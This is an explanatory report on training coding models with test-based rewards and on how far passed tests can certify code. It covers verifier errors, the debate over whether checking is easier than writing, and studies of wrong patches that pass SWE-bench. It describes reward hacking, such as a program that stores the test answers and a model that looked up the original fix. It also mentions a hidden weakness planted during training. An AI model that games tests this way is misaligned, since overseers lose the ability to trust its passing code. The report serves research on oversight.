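# Whether test-based rewards can train and verify superhuman coding systems

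## How test results become rewards

A large language model can learn to write software from the results of running its own code. During training, the model writes a program for a task, a computer runs the program against tests, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that programs like the ones that passed become more likely, without anyone having to read the code. AI companies now rely heavily on this method. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check whether an answer is right.

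So far, skilled programmers have been able to read some of the programs that pass the tests and notice bad ones. If models write code that their overseers cannot judge this way, the tests become the only check, and it matters much more how reliably a pass indicates good code.

A test consists of an input, or a short scenario of use, and a rule for deciding whether the program behaved correctly. For a function that returns the median of a list of numbers (the middle value when the numbers are sorted), one test might supply the list (5, 1, 4) and expect 4. Software engineers call the source of the right answer the oracle. Here the oracle is a person who worked out the answer by hand, but it can also be a formula or an older program that people already trust. Several tests together make a test suite. The verifier is the automatic procedure that runs the program on the suite's inputs, checks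 the outputs against each test's rule, and returns pass or fail.

### One training step

Training on such results is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the term to the training recipe for the model Tülu 3 and credits the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the approach. Earlier practice relied on a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces that model with a mechanical check, which costs little and needs no human graders.

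In each training step, the model receives a task and writes several programs for it, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. The verifier runs each program and gives it a score, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm compares each program's score with the group's average, then slightly changes the model's internal numbers to make the above-average programs more likely and the below-average ones less likely. A pass therefore counts for much more on a task that most attempts fail than on an easy one. The model learns nothing from a step in which every program gets the same score.

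Suppose the median task has a suite of three tests: the list (3) should give 3, (5, 1, 4) should give 4, and (2, 9, 7, 1, 8) should give 7. The model writes four programs.

| Program | Score | Compared with the average of 0.75 | Answer for (1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list and returns the middle number, or the mean of the two middle numbers if the length is even | 1 | +0.25 | 2.5, correct |
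| Sorts the list and always returns one middle element | 1 | +0.25 | 3, wrong |
| Looks up the three test lists in a table and returns the stored answers | 1 | +0.25 | none |
| Returns the middle element without sorting | 0 | −0.75 | 3, wrong |

The suite catches the last program, but only one of the three tests exposes the missing sort. In (2, 9, 7, 1, 8), for example, the median, 7, is already in the middle, so the program passes. The other three programs all receive the same reward, although only one of them computes medians. Gupta and Joshi note more generally that the training algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

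The program that sorts and returns one middle element is an example of false acceptance, in which a wrong program passes the tests. It looks like an honest attempt, and the tests don't catch the error because all three lists have an odd length. If a fourth test used (1, 2, 3, 4) and expected 2.5, only the first program would pass. It would score 0.75 above the new average, and the other three would each score 0.25 below it. The opposite error is false rejection, in which a correct program fails. For instance, a checker that compares answers as text may reject "0.5" because its answer key has "1/2".

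The lookup table is also a wrong program that passes, but the way it passes makes it an example of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, treats reward hacking as a special case of false acceptance. Ordinary false acceptances come from gaps in the tests, while a model that hacks the reward exploits information it should not have relied on, such as a leaked solution. NIST, the US standards agency, argued in 2025 that for measurement, a solution should be judged by whether it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

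Neither the specification (the statement of what the program must do, here a single sentence) nor the tests determine what the function should do with an empty list. A program could return zero, return a special "no value" marker or stop with an error. The choice may matter a lot to the user. If the function summarises a day's readings from a thermometer that was switched off, returning zero puts a false temperature into the record. This is a specification gap, a difference between what the specification or its tests require and what the user needs. Writing more tests from the same sentence would not close the gap, because somebody first has to decide what the function should do.

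### Tasks from real software projects

Exercises like the median are too small to teach a model to work on large programs, so developers also use the history of real software. Projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop code, keep their bug reports, called issues, and the proposed changes that address them, called pull requests. An accepted pull request often contains new tests along with the fix.

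*The Verification Horizon* describes an automated pipeline that turns this record into a training task. The pipeline picks an accepted pull request that links to an issue and separates the fix from the tests in that change. It restores the repository, the project's collection of files, to its state before the fix and builds a self-contained software environment in which the project runs. It then tests the verifier twice. The verifier must report a failure when the new tests are in place but the bug is still there, and a pass once the fix is added. If either check goes wrong, an AI agent repairs the verifier and tries again. In training, the model receives the problem description and the unrepaired code. The accepted fix serves as the reference solution, a solution that people accept as correct and compare others against.

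The median function could have gone through the same process. A user of a statistics library might report that the version with one middle element returns 3 for (1, 2, 3, 4). A maintainer would then correct the function and add a test that expects 2.5. That test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so it is called a "fail-to-pass" test. The three original tests pass on both versions, so they are "pass-to-pass" tests. Developers keep these in the verifier so that a model cannot earn the reward by fixing one thing and breaking another. *GLM-5* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describe the training of two recent models, both report using the two kinds of test together.

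The number of such environments has grown fast. *GLM-5*, from February 2026, reports over 10,000 in nine programming languages. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports over 100,000 in twelve. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues built 807,693, and the Qwen Team used their pipeline.

At that scale, no person inspects each task, and the automation fails in mundane ways. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* warns that a check that looks only at whether the test command ended without an error code can approve an environment in which the intended tests never ran. The report's own pipeline instead reads the detailed test output and accepts an environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests appear and the results repeat from run to run. Even after improvements, the pipeline successfully builds an environment in 57.2% of attempts, up from 16.5%.

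Requiring tests to fail before the fix and pass after it is also a modest standard. It shows that the tests can tell the broken program from the repaired one, but not that they match the task as the model sees it. The Qwen Team found task descriptions that were only a few words long or pointed to private chat discussions, and tests that a program could pass only by reproducing a spelling mistake from the original fix.

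Developers therefore add another review. For Beam, this review removes tasks if a solver couldn't work out every tested requirement from the visible description, or if a trivial or incomplete program could pass. The Qwen Team built an AI judge to do similar filtering. Training on the filtered tasks improved a Qwen model's results on two programming benchmarks and left them about the same on a third, so the filtering seems worthwhile. However, the judge agreed less well with human reviewers on whether tests matched the description than on whether the description was clear.

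### When reading the code is no longer enough

In this report, a coding system is superhuman if its human overseers cannot reliably judge its code by reading it in the time available. A model that writes competent code faster than anyone can read it meets this definition, even if some experts are better programmers.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent built on GPT-5, added in August 2025. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment,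 Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

Any exact time horizon in hours is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the pace of doubling barely changed under different assumptions, but that plausible errors in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Everyday work is also messier than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimated that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own,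 compared with a 25% success rate for writing the code that runs its models for users. Models are thus strongest on work that a test can check, which is the kind of work that test-based rewards can train.

Even an unreliable model can produce more output than people can check. According to METR, agents typically work several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, at list prices, and that usage at the 90th percentile reached $23,000. Some of that usage goes toward work other than finished code, but the sums suggest how much a careful reviewer would have to read.

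People cannot review every attempt a model makes during training. If a model attempted each of the 807,693 *SWE-Universe* tasks eight times, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each attempt would need more than 500 working years. *The Verification Horizon* rates expert review highly for capturing what users want and for being hard to game, but concludes that it cannot scale.

### A training signal and a safety certificate

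Developers use test suites both to train models and to decide whether a particular program is safe to run. A suite can be good enough for training but far too weak for that decision.

For training, the suite has to improve the model over many tasks. The three median tests help by penalising the program that does not sort the list. They miss the careless handling of even-length lists, but the tests for some later task may penalise it. Some scoring errors are tolerable in training, provided that the model does not learn to exploit them.

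Certification concerns one program and one decision. Suppose a hospital wants to use the median function to summarise a patient's blood-pressure readings. It needs to know whether this program is correct on the inputs it will receive. Even if the model's programs are good on average, this one could give a wrong answer whenever the number of readings is even, and three passes on odd-length lists are poor evidence that it will not.

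Using the same tests to train a model and to measure it makes the evidence weaker still. Once a suite has served as a reward, the model's programs pass it partly because training favoured programs that pass it. Developers therefore hold some tests out of training and use them only to measure the model. These held-out tests would catch the lookup table, since it stores answers for only the original three lists. They would catch the other faulty program only if their author had thought to include a list with an even number of elements.

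## The argument that checking code is easier than writing it

Training on test results relies on an old idea, that checking a piece of work takes less effort and skill than producing it. If that is true of software, people can go on supervising a coding system more capable than they are, because they can judge its programs by what the programs do. The argument runs like this:

1. To judge a program, an overseer needs to recognise right behaviour but does not need to understand the method behind it.
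2. Running a program shows its behaviour, which a test can compare with the right answer.
3. The right answer stays the same however clever the program's author is.
4. So tests keep working when the author is cleverer than the overseer.

If a program says that the median of (5, 1, 4) is 4, a person can confirm the answer by noticing that one of the other numbers is smaller and one is larger. This check works whether the program sorted the list or used a method that no human has thought of. Jan Leike (2023) made the same point about chess in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while he was an alignment researcher at OpenAI. People can see who won a game without understanding the winner's strategy, and knowing who won was enough to train chess programs by reinforcement learning.

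*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains the success of coding models in similar terms. A model finds candidate programs by statistical guesswork, and a separate, deterministic check sorts the good guesses from the bad. Fields without an independent check cannot split the work this way.

There is also some evidence that running code is a better basis for a reward than reading it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained a model to build web pages under several AI judges. Judges that relied on source code and fixed screenshots gave longer code higher scores, so the model wrote longer and longer code. A judge that scored how the page responded to clicks and typing in a live browser did not reward extra length, and the model trained under it reached higher test scores.

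### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turns the idea into a prediction about which tasks AI will master. His "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei, an AI researcher, lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

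- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, and does more than accept or reject them.

A programming exercise with a good test suite does well on most of these. A pass or fail result does not rank solutions, but Wei notes that averaging results over many examples gives a graded score.

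Wei adds that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it. Reading code to check that it is correct is tedious, but once someone has written tests with ample coverage, anyone can quickly check any number of solutions. Leetcode, a website of programming exercises, works this way. This suits reinforcement learning particularly well, because tests written once can score many attempts.

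*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) observes that the research which found checking easier than solving gave the checker a standard to check against. Someone has to write that standard, which is itself a generation task. For example, it is easy to recognise that 4 is the right median of (5, 1, 4), but harder to think, unprompted, of everything a median function must handle, including the empty list.

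Wei's prediction has held up well where the checks are strong. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which mathematical expressions a computer can evaluate efficiently. Both also supplied versions that a computer can check step by step, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

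The argument holds less consistently for ordinary software, as Wei's own examples show. He says that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. He also says that for some data-processing programs, following and verifying another person's code takes as long as writing the program afresh. The layperson can judge the website quickly because they use it without reading its code. But uploading a photo and seeing it appear shows only that uploading works, not whether the site stores passwords safely or whether the photo would survive a server failure.

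### The assistant that points out bugs

Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) defends the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, using examples from outside software. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build, and spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play. At NeurIPS, a large AI conference, writing a paper might take more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend about twelve hours in total assessing it. Yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

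The conference figure is weaker evidence than it looks. NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so two committees that rejected papers at random at the usual rate would also agree on most of them. Committees can also agree because they overlooked the same flaw. Leike himself gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample, since buyers cannot evaluate them without laboratory equipment and the market is full of poor ones.

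Leike proposes giving the overseer of a software-writing model a second model as an assistant. If the first model writes an entire codebase, people cannot reliably evaluate it alone because they are bad at finding subtle bugs. The second model can point to a particular line and give an input on which the code does the wrong thing. Confirming that claim is much easier than finding the bug. In an experiment Leike cites, people who saw a model's criticisms of written summaries found 50% more flaws than people working without them.

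The proposal works because a real bug usually has a short demonstration. Anyone can run the program on the input that triggers the bug and see it fail, without the skill needed to find the bug. There is no similar way to show that a program has no bugs. Leike acknowledged in his talk that the assistant might not find every bug, and that proving a bug might require a complicated test case. The overseer would then need another assistant to look for mistakes in the test case, and would have to know when to trust that assistant.

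Finding the failing input is also a separate skill. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) gave models incorrect programs from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked for inputs that would make them fail. The models often couldn't find one, even when they were given a correct solution. Models have improved enormously since February 2025, so the result is no guide to current ability, but it does show that a model can have a correct solution and still miss the error in an incorrect one.

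Leike has since become more optimistic about alignment in general, but he does not think the principle settles the question for superhuman systems. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they cannot, he expects training to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

### Wentworth's objection

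John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the intuition comes from a biased sample of problems. People who say that checking is easier than solving often have in mind NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are far harder to solve than to check, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, which remained unproved in early December 2026. Wentworth accepts that the conjecture is probably true, but he objects that NP problems are easy to check by definition, so the intuition amounts to the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check.

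A small change to a question can mean that its answer no longer has a short proof. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the data could confirm that the route visited every place and add up its length. Proving that no shorter route existed, which is a claim about all possible routes, took researchers another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine.

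Similarly, a claim that a program is correct covers every input the program might receive, while a few passed tests cover only a few of them. One failing input is enough to show that the program is wrong. For fast programs with inputs of limited length and a clear rule for right answers, "does this program ever fail?" is an NP problem. A failing input serves as a short proof that is easy to check but can be extremely hard to find. For example, a program might take true-or-false values for the variables in a long logical formula and report whether they make the formula true. If the specification requires the program always to answer "false", finding a bug means finding values that satisfy the formula, which is the textbook example of a hard NP problem. The asymmetry that Leike relies on is therefore real, but it favours the person who claims that a bug exists over the person who claims that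 none does.

Wentworth's own example is more extreme, because writing the program is easy but checking it is impossible in general. It is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops, since a program that prints a word and stops will do. But no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. Rice's theorem extends this impossibility to every non-trivial property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks.

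These theorems are about procedures that must handle all programs. People can still tell that a program that prints one word will stop, and an overseer who can choose which programs to accept may never have to deal with the hard ones.

### Sending doubtful programs back

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long argued that people can delegate difficult work to AI systems, made roughly that reply. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and someone brings you one that measures 6.0000001 inches. Deciding whether it qualifies would take precise instruments and a philosophical discussion of what "tall" means, but you can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, if you ask for a program that halts and receive one that stops only when it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, you can ask for a different program. Competent reviewers already send back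 code they cannot follow.

Wentworth answered that sending back doubtful cases works only if the overseer can tell which cases are doubtful. An author searching for programs that fool the checker will look for ones that seem perfectly clear. In an example from Leike's 2022 essay, someone can plant a hidden weakness in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick would see nothing to question in the training code.

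The author does not need any intention to deceive. Because reinforcement learning amplifies whatever passes, training itself can do the searching.

Christiano agreed that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but argued that it is quite easy to verify a correct claim that it has one, and that overseers will have AI systems to make such claims. He had looked at entries in a contest for C programs that appear innocent but secretly misbehave, and found that a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that was still hard to confirm after it had been pointed out.

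Wentworth replied that he would not expect to notice such examples even if they were common, and that juries often seem unable to judge which lawyer is right. Christiano answered that people can look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. Also, if Alice says that a software system has a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in, an option that lawyers in a courtroom don't have.

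Christiano has the stronger argument about individual flaws. An attack that succeeds when run is excellent evidence of a flaw, and that evidence does not depend on the overseer's understanding. But finding and repairing many flaws does not show that none remain. To infer that, the overseer has to believe that whoever searches for flaws is at least as good at finding them as the code's author is at producing ones that escape notice, and running the program cannot show whether this is true.

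Leike also asks whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it if the evaluator isn't allowed to run it, because it might contain something that attacks the computer it runs on. He suggests that rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

### Knowing what to check

Some of Wentworth's other examples have little to do with deceptive authors or difficult computations. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he imagines hiring a contractor to write part of an app and receiving a large chunk of C code. He needs to know whether the code does what he wants and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools, which prove mathematically that a program meets a specification, are one way to check both. But stating what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code, and often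 he doesn't understand what he wants well enough to state it at all.

Wentworth describes such problems as lying outside NP. A commenter reasonably objected that this makes them sound like very demanding calculations. Choosing the best refrigerator for one's own long-term values becomes a calculation only once someone has written down what counts as best. This makes the difficulty worse for test-based rewards, because neither a faster computer nor a better bug-finder would remove it. Even a median function has this problem, since someone must decide what it should return for an empty list.

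Wentworth believes that most purchases go wrong in this way. A buyer can check in a second that a chair is good for sitting on. Months later the buyer's neck hurts because the chair, desk and screen together hold the head at an awkward angle, and the cause takes some effort to work out. Since buyers don't notice such defects in the shop, manufacturers have little reason to remove them.

Several people replied that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim. Christiano's position is that checking is *easier than* making, and Wentworth's examples show only that checking is not *easy*. A person who cannot detect every flaw in a keyboard is still much better off buying one than building one. The distinction is fair, and it matters for test suites. If checking code is easier than writing it, delegating the programming saves effort, but a particular program may still be unfit for a hospital. The hospital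 needs the check to be good enough in absolute terms, however hard the program would have been to write.

Wentworth replied that his argument holds even if most properties are easy to check. If a system's safety depends on even one property that nobody can check, people cannot safely delegate the work to it. He was discussing outsourcing alignment research, where he thinks failure would mean human extinction. Failures in most commercial software do far less harm, and users tolerate many undiscovered flaws.

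### The claim that the asymmetry is reversing

In *The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026, the Qwen Team argues that for coding agents, checking code is no longer easier than writing it. The team, which is part of a company that trains coding models, says that sophisticated candidate programs have become easy to produce and that verifying them reliably is now the harder problem.

The team gives two reasons. First, people's intentions are incomplete, and people often cannot say what they expected until a program violates it. Second, training widens the gap between the intention and the check, because the model learns to exploit any difference between them. The team saw this when a model began using shortcuts to pass, such as looking up the original fix.

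A good verifier, on this account, has to meet three demands. *Scalability* means that the signal is cheap enough to produce in the quantities that training requires. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's real intent the signal reflects. *Robustness* means that the verifier's judgments hold up on varied and hostile inputs, and under pressure from a model that keeps getting better. The team finds that the usual methods each satisfy two of the three:

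| Verifier | Scalability | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests (tests of small parts of a program) | Good | Poor: "only a thin layer of intent" | Fairly good |
| AI judge | Good | Good | Poor |
| Human expert | Poor | Good | Good |

The paper concludes that no fixed reward will stay effective as models improve, and that developers must keep rebuilding the verifier alongside the model.

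The evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports the claim of a reversal. The Qwen Team shows that verifiers have gaps, that models find them, and that repairing the verifier helps. It does not compare the effort of verifying a program with the effort of writing it, which a claim of reversal would require. The team also relies on tests more than its thesis might suggest. When it built an AI evaluator for whole software projects, it measured the evaluator's accuracy by comparing its scores with those from the projects' original test suites.

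*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets almost the same requirements but reaches a different conclusion about code. A verifier should be sound, meaning that it accepts only true claims. Checking a candidate should require far less work than generating one, and a model trained against the verifier should not be able to systematically earn rewards for false claims. The paper says that such verifiers exist today only for formal domains, in which it includes program execution.

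Much of the conflict between the papers comes from differences in what the verifier is meant to establish. Running a program is an excellent way to check that it returned 4 for the list (5, 1, 4). The Qwen Team asks whether the program does what its user wanted, and the same run provides only a little evidence of that.

### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides accept that running a program reliably shows how it behaves on that run, and that confirming a bug that has been demonstrated is easier than finding one. They disagree about three other matters.

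How well Wei's conditions describe a program depends on which of its properties matter. They fit well if the program's job is to return correct answers to well-defined questions. But a list of inputs and expected outputs may not cover security, behaviour in unforeseen situations or how easily people can change the program later. A script that someone will use once and delete has few important properties beyond its output, while a payment system has many.

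Another question is what share of the code's important properties can be checked by running it. A bug in a median function shows up the first time a test uses a list that triggers it. But a fault that needs a rare combination of events may not show up in years of use, and confusing code can run perfectly. Optimists who want only a training signal don't need execution to reveal everything, but Wentworth's point about a single unchecked property applies fully to certification.

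The last question is whether the author optimises against the check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* gives a simple model of the case where it does not. A generator produces N candidates, and an imperfect verifier selects the one it scores highest. If the verifier's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, the expected gain in true quality is ρ times the gain from a perfect verifier. With a correlation of 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the paper's simulation gave 50.2% of the perfect verifier's gain, so selecting by a mediocre check's scores still improves the result.

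The model assumes that the correlation stays constant as the search continues. But the same paper cites a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues optimised against a learned judge, and the judge's scores kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* treats program execution as safe from this kind of failure, whereas the Qwen Team expects it to eventually affect any test suite that developers leave unchanged.

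## What a passed test suite shows about a program

A passed test shows that a program gave the right answer on one input. What a pass shows about other inputs depends on how the tester chose the test and how the program came to pass it. Part of this can be worked out mathematically. To study the rest, researchers have searched for mistakes in programs that passed. Their estimates of the share that are wrong range from under 1% to more than half.

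### What testing can prove

Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit in a computer at his university that multiplied two 27-digit binary numbers. There are 2^54 pairs of such numbers, about 18 quadrillion. Each multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

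Dijkstra concluded that testers cannot establish that a program is correct without looking at how it works inside. He added that this becomes more urgent as programs grow. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. With 1,000 components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, the probability is about 37%. Overseers who cannot judge code by reading it will find his advice hard to follow, unless the code comes with a proof that a computer can check.

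The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to its title, which is that trying every input proves a function correct if there are few enough inputs. A failed test shows a bug only if the test's expected answer is right, and in many tests in current use it isn't.

Faster computers would shorten Dijkstra's 10,000 years, but Rice's theorem implies that no procedure, however fast the computer, can decide for every program whether it "returns the median of every list".

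The proof shows that such a procedure could also decide which programs halt. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P and then returns the median of its own input. The new program returns the median if P halts and returns nothing if P runs forever. A perfect median-checker could therefore determine, for every P, whether it halts, and no procedure can do that.

Rice's theorem implies that any verifier that always answers "pass" or "fail" must be wrong about some programs. The theorem still allows a verifier that accepts only programs with a valid proof and rejects some correct ones. It doesn't apply to a narrower claim such as "returns the right answers for these three lists within a second", which a computer can settle by running the program. It also gives no error rate, so it is consistent with a verifier that errs only once in a century.

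### A bound on the failure rate

Statistics can supply a number, under strict conditions. Suppose that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the program will meet in use, and that each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that N tests all pass is then (1 − p)^N. To find the highest failure rate that fits a perfect record reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

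(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N. A program that fails more often than this would pass all N tests less than 5% of the time. If a program passes all N tests, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/N.

With 100 tests the limit is 3%. A program that passed all 100 could still give about 30 wrong answers if a hospital ran it 1,000 times. Its true failure rate may well be zero, but 100 passes cannot show that. The approximation is too crude for the three median tests from the first section, where the exact formula gives a limit of 63%. Even if someone had drawn those three lists at random from real use, the program could pass all three and still be wrong more often than right.

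A program has to pass about three billion tests in a row to support a claim that it fails at most once in a billion runs. One computer running ten tests a second would take nine and a half years to do this, and a thousand such computers would take three and a half days. This is feasible for some software, as long as an automatic oracle can supply three billion correct answers.

Safety engineers often set a much harder target. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission. A flight controller reads its sensors at least ten times a second, so one mission contains at least 360,000 runs, and the failure rate per run has to be below about 3 in a quadrillion (10^15). One copy of a system that just met this target would operate for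 an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 1.32 years. They thought few real systems would qualify, since systems that rarely receive inputs usually do more computing on each one, and checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

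They also considered whether developers could do better by repairing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment whose data they used, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 repairs to meet the flight target, and the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

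### When the bound no longer holds

Programmers usually pick test cases they expect to cause trouble, often for good reason, rather than drawing them at random from real use. If only one list in 10,000 has an even number of elements, 100 random tests have about a 1% chance of including one, whereas a tester who thinks of the case needs a single test. But there is no formula for calculating a program's failure rate from the hand-picked tests it passes. If the tester never thinks of even-length lists, a median program that always returns one middle element will pass a million tests. If half the lists in use have even length, it may be wrong on almost half of them.

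Random tests also lose their value when the program is used differently. Passing tests on a sample of last year's inputs is little evidence that the program will handle data from a new type of sensor, or withstand an attacker who searches for the one input that breaks it.

The derivation also assumes that the program was finished before anyone drew the tests. The lookup table from the first section always passes its tests, however many there are and however often it fails on other lists. Selecting programs by their test results is a weaker kind of fitting. If a model writes 1,000 programs that each fail on 3% of inputs, about 48 will pass 100 random tests by luck. A developer who keeps those 48 has programs no better than the rest. The 95% describes how reliable the method is for one program chosen before testing, not the share of surviving programs that are good.

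Reinforcement learning selects for programs that pass the training tests at every step, so passing those tests puts no bound on a program's failure rate. Fresh tests from real use restore the bound. If the developer then uses the results to repair the program or choose another, the next claim needs new tests.

A pass is still evidence that a program is correct when the bound does not hold, but a passing program is less likely to be correct on tasks the model gets right less often. Suppose a suite passes 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. If half of a model's attempts are correct, 90% of the programs that pass are correct. On a harder task where only one attempt in twenty is correct, only 32% of the programs that pass the same suite are correct.

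### Wrong patches that pass

Most of the evidence about real test suites comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that turn GitHub issues into tasks. The model submits a patch, or set of code changes, and a verifier runs tests from the original pull request. The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. OpenAI released it in 2024, after professional developers screened the tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions.

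Some wrong patches pass because the verifier runs only some of the project's tests. SWE-bench Verified uses only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss a patch that breaks something tested in other files. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of the developers' tests on patches from three coding agents that had passed the benchmark. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. This error takes little work to fix, since the missing tests already exist.

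Other wrong patches pass because nobody wrote the test that would catch them. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a charting library. The patch was supposed to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its inputs x and y. The original test used data with values missing from both inputs together. One agent's patch passed that test but failed with an error when only x had missing values.

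The team had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task, then looked for patches that passed the original tests but behaved differently from the reference solution on the new ones. Two authors checked by hand whether the original tests were to blame. They found weak tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, 28.4% of the passing patches in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong. These percentages do not apply to either benchmark as a whole, because they cover only the tasks with weak tests.

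A more thorough search finds far more errors. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, built its tests in two stages. A model first wrote tests for lines of code that the original tests never ran. It then wrote faulty versions of the reference solution that still passed the tests, and new tests to reject them. The team ran the resulting tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. The tests from UTBoost rejected 105 of those patches, about 1%. The new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.78%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

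The team inspected the new tests by hand and found that on 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests wrongly required details specific to the reference solution. It corrected those tests before calculating the 19.78% figure. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, about 15%.

One SWE-ABS example also raises the question of what makes a patch wrong. The task was to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The reference solution converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches skip this step and fail if someone has set the password as a number, but they passed because the original test used only a text password. SWE-ABS counts all 25 as wrong, which is reasonable if users do set numeric passwords, but the paper's summary of the issue does not mention such passwords.

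Wang and colleagues used their tool to compare passing patches with the reference solutions and found that 29.6% behaved differently on some new test. They examined 77 of those patches by hand and judged only 28.6% to be certainly wrong. One wrong patch was meant to stop a geometry function from rejecting valid points as having imaginary coordinates. It switched the check off in the affected mode, so the function also accepted points that did have them. Many other differences came from reasonable choices that the issue had left open. From the confirmed errors and the tests that the verifier had not run, the researchers estimated that the agents' reported success rates were about six percentage points too high.

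### Judging patches by the task description

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the task description to avoid treating the reference solution as the only right answer. For each run that passed, an AI agent splits the description into separate requirements, looks for ones that the patch may violate, and writes a test. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then checks that the description requires what the test checks. If this agent accepts the test, the run is "refuted".

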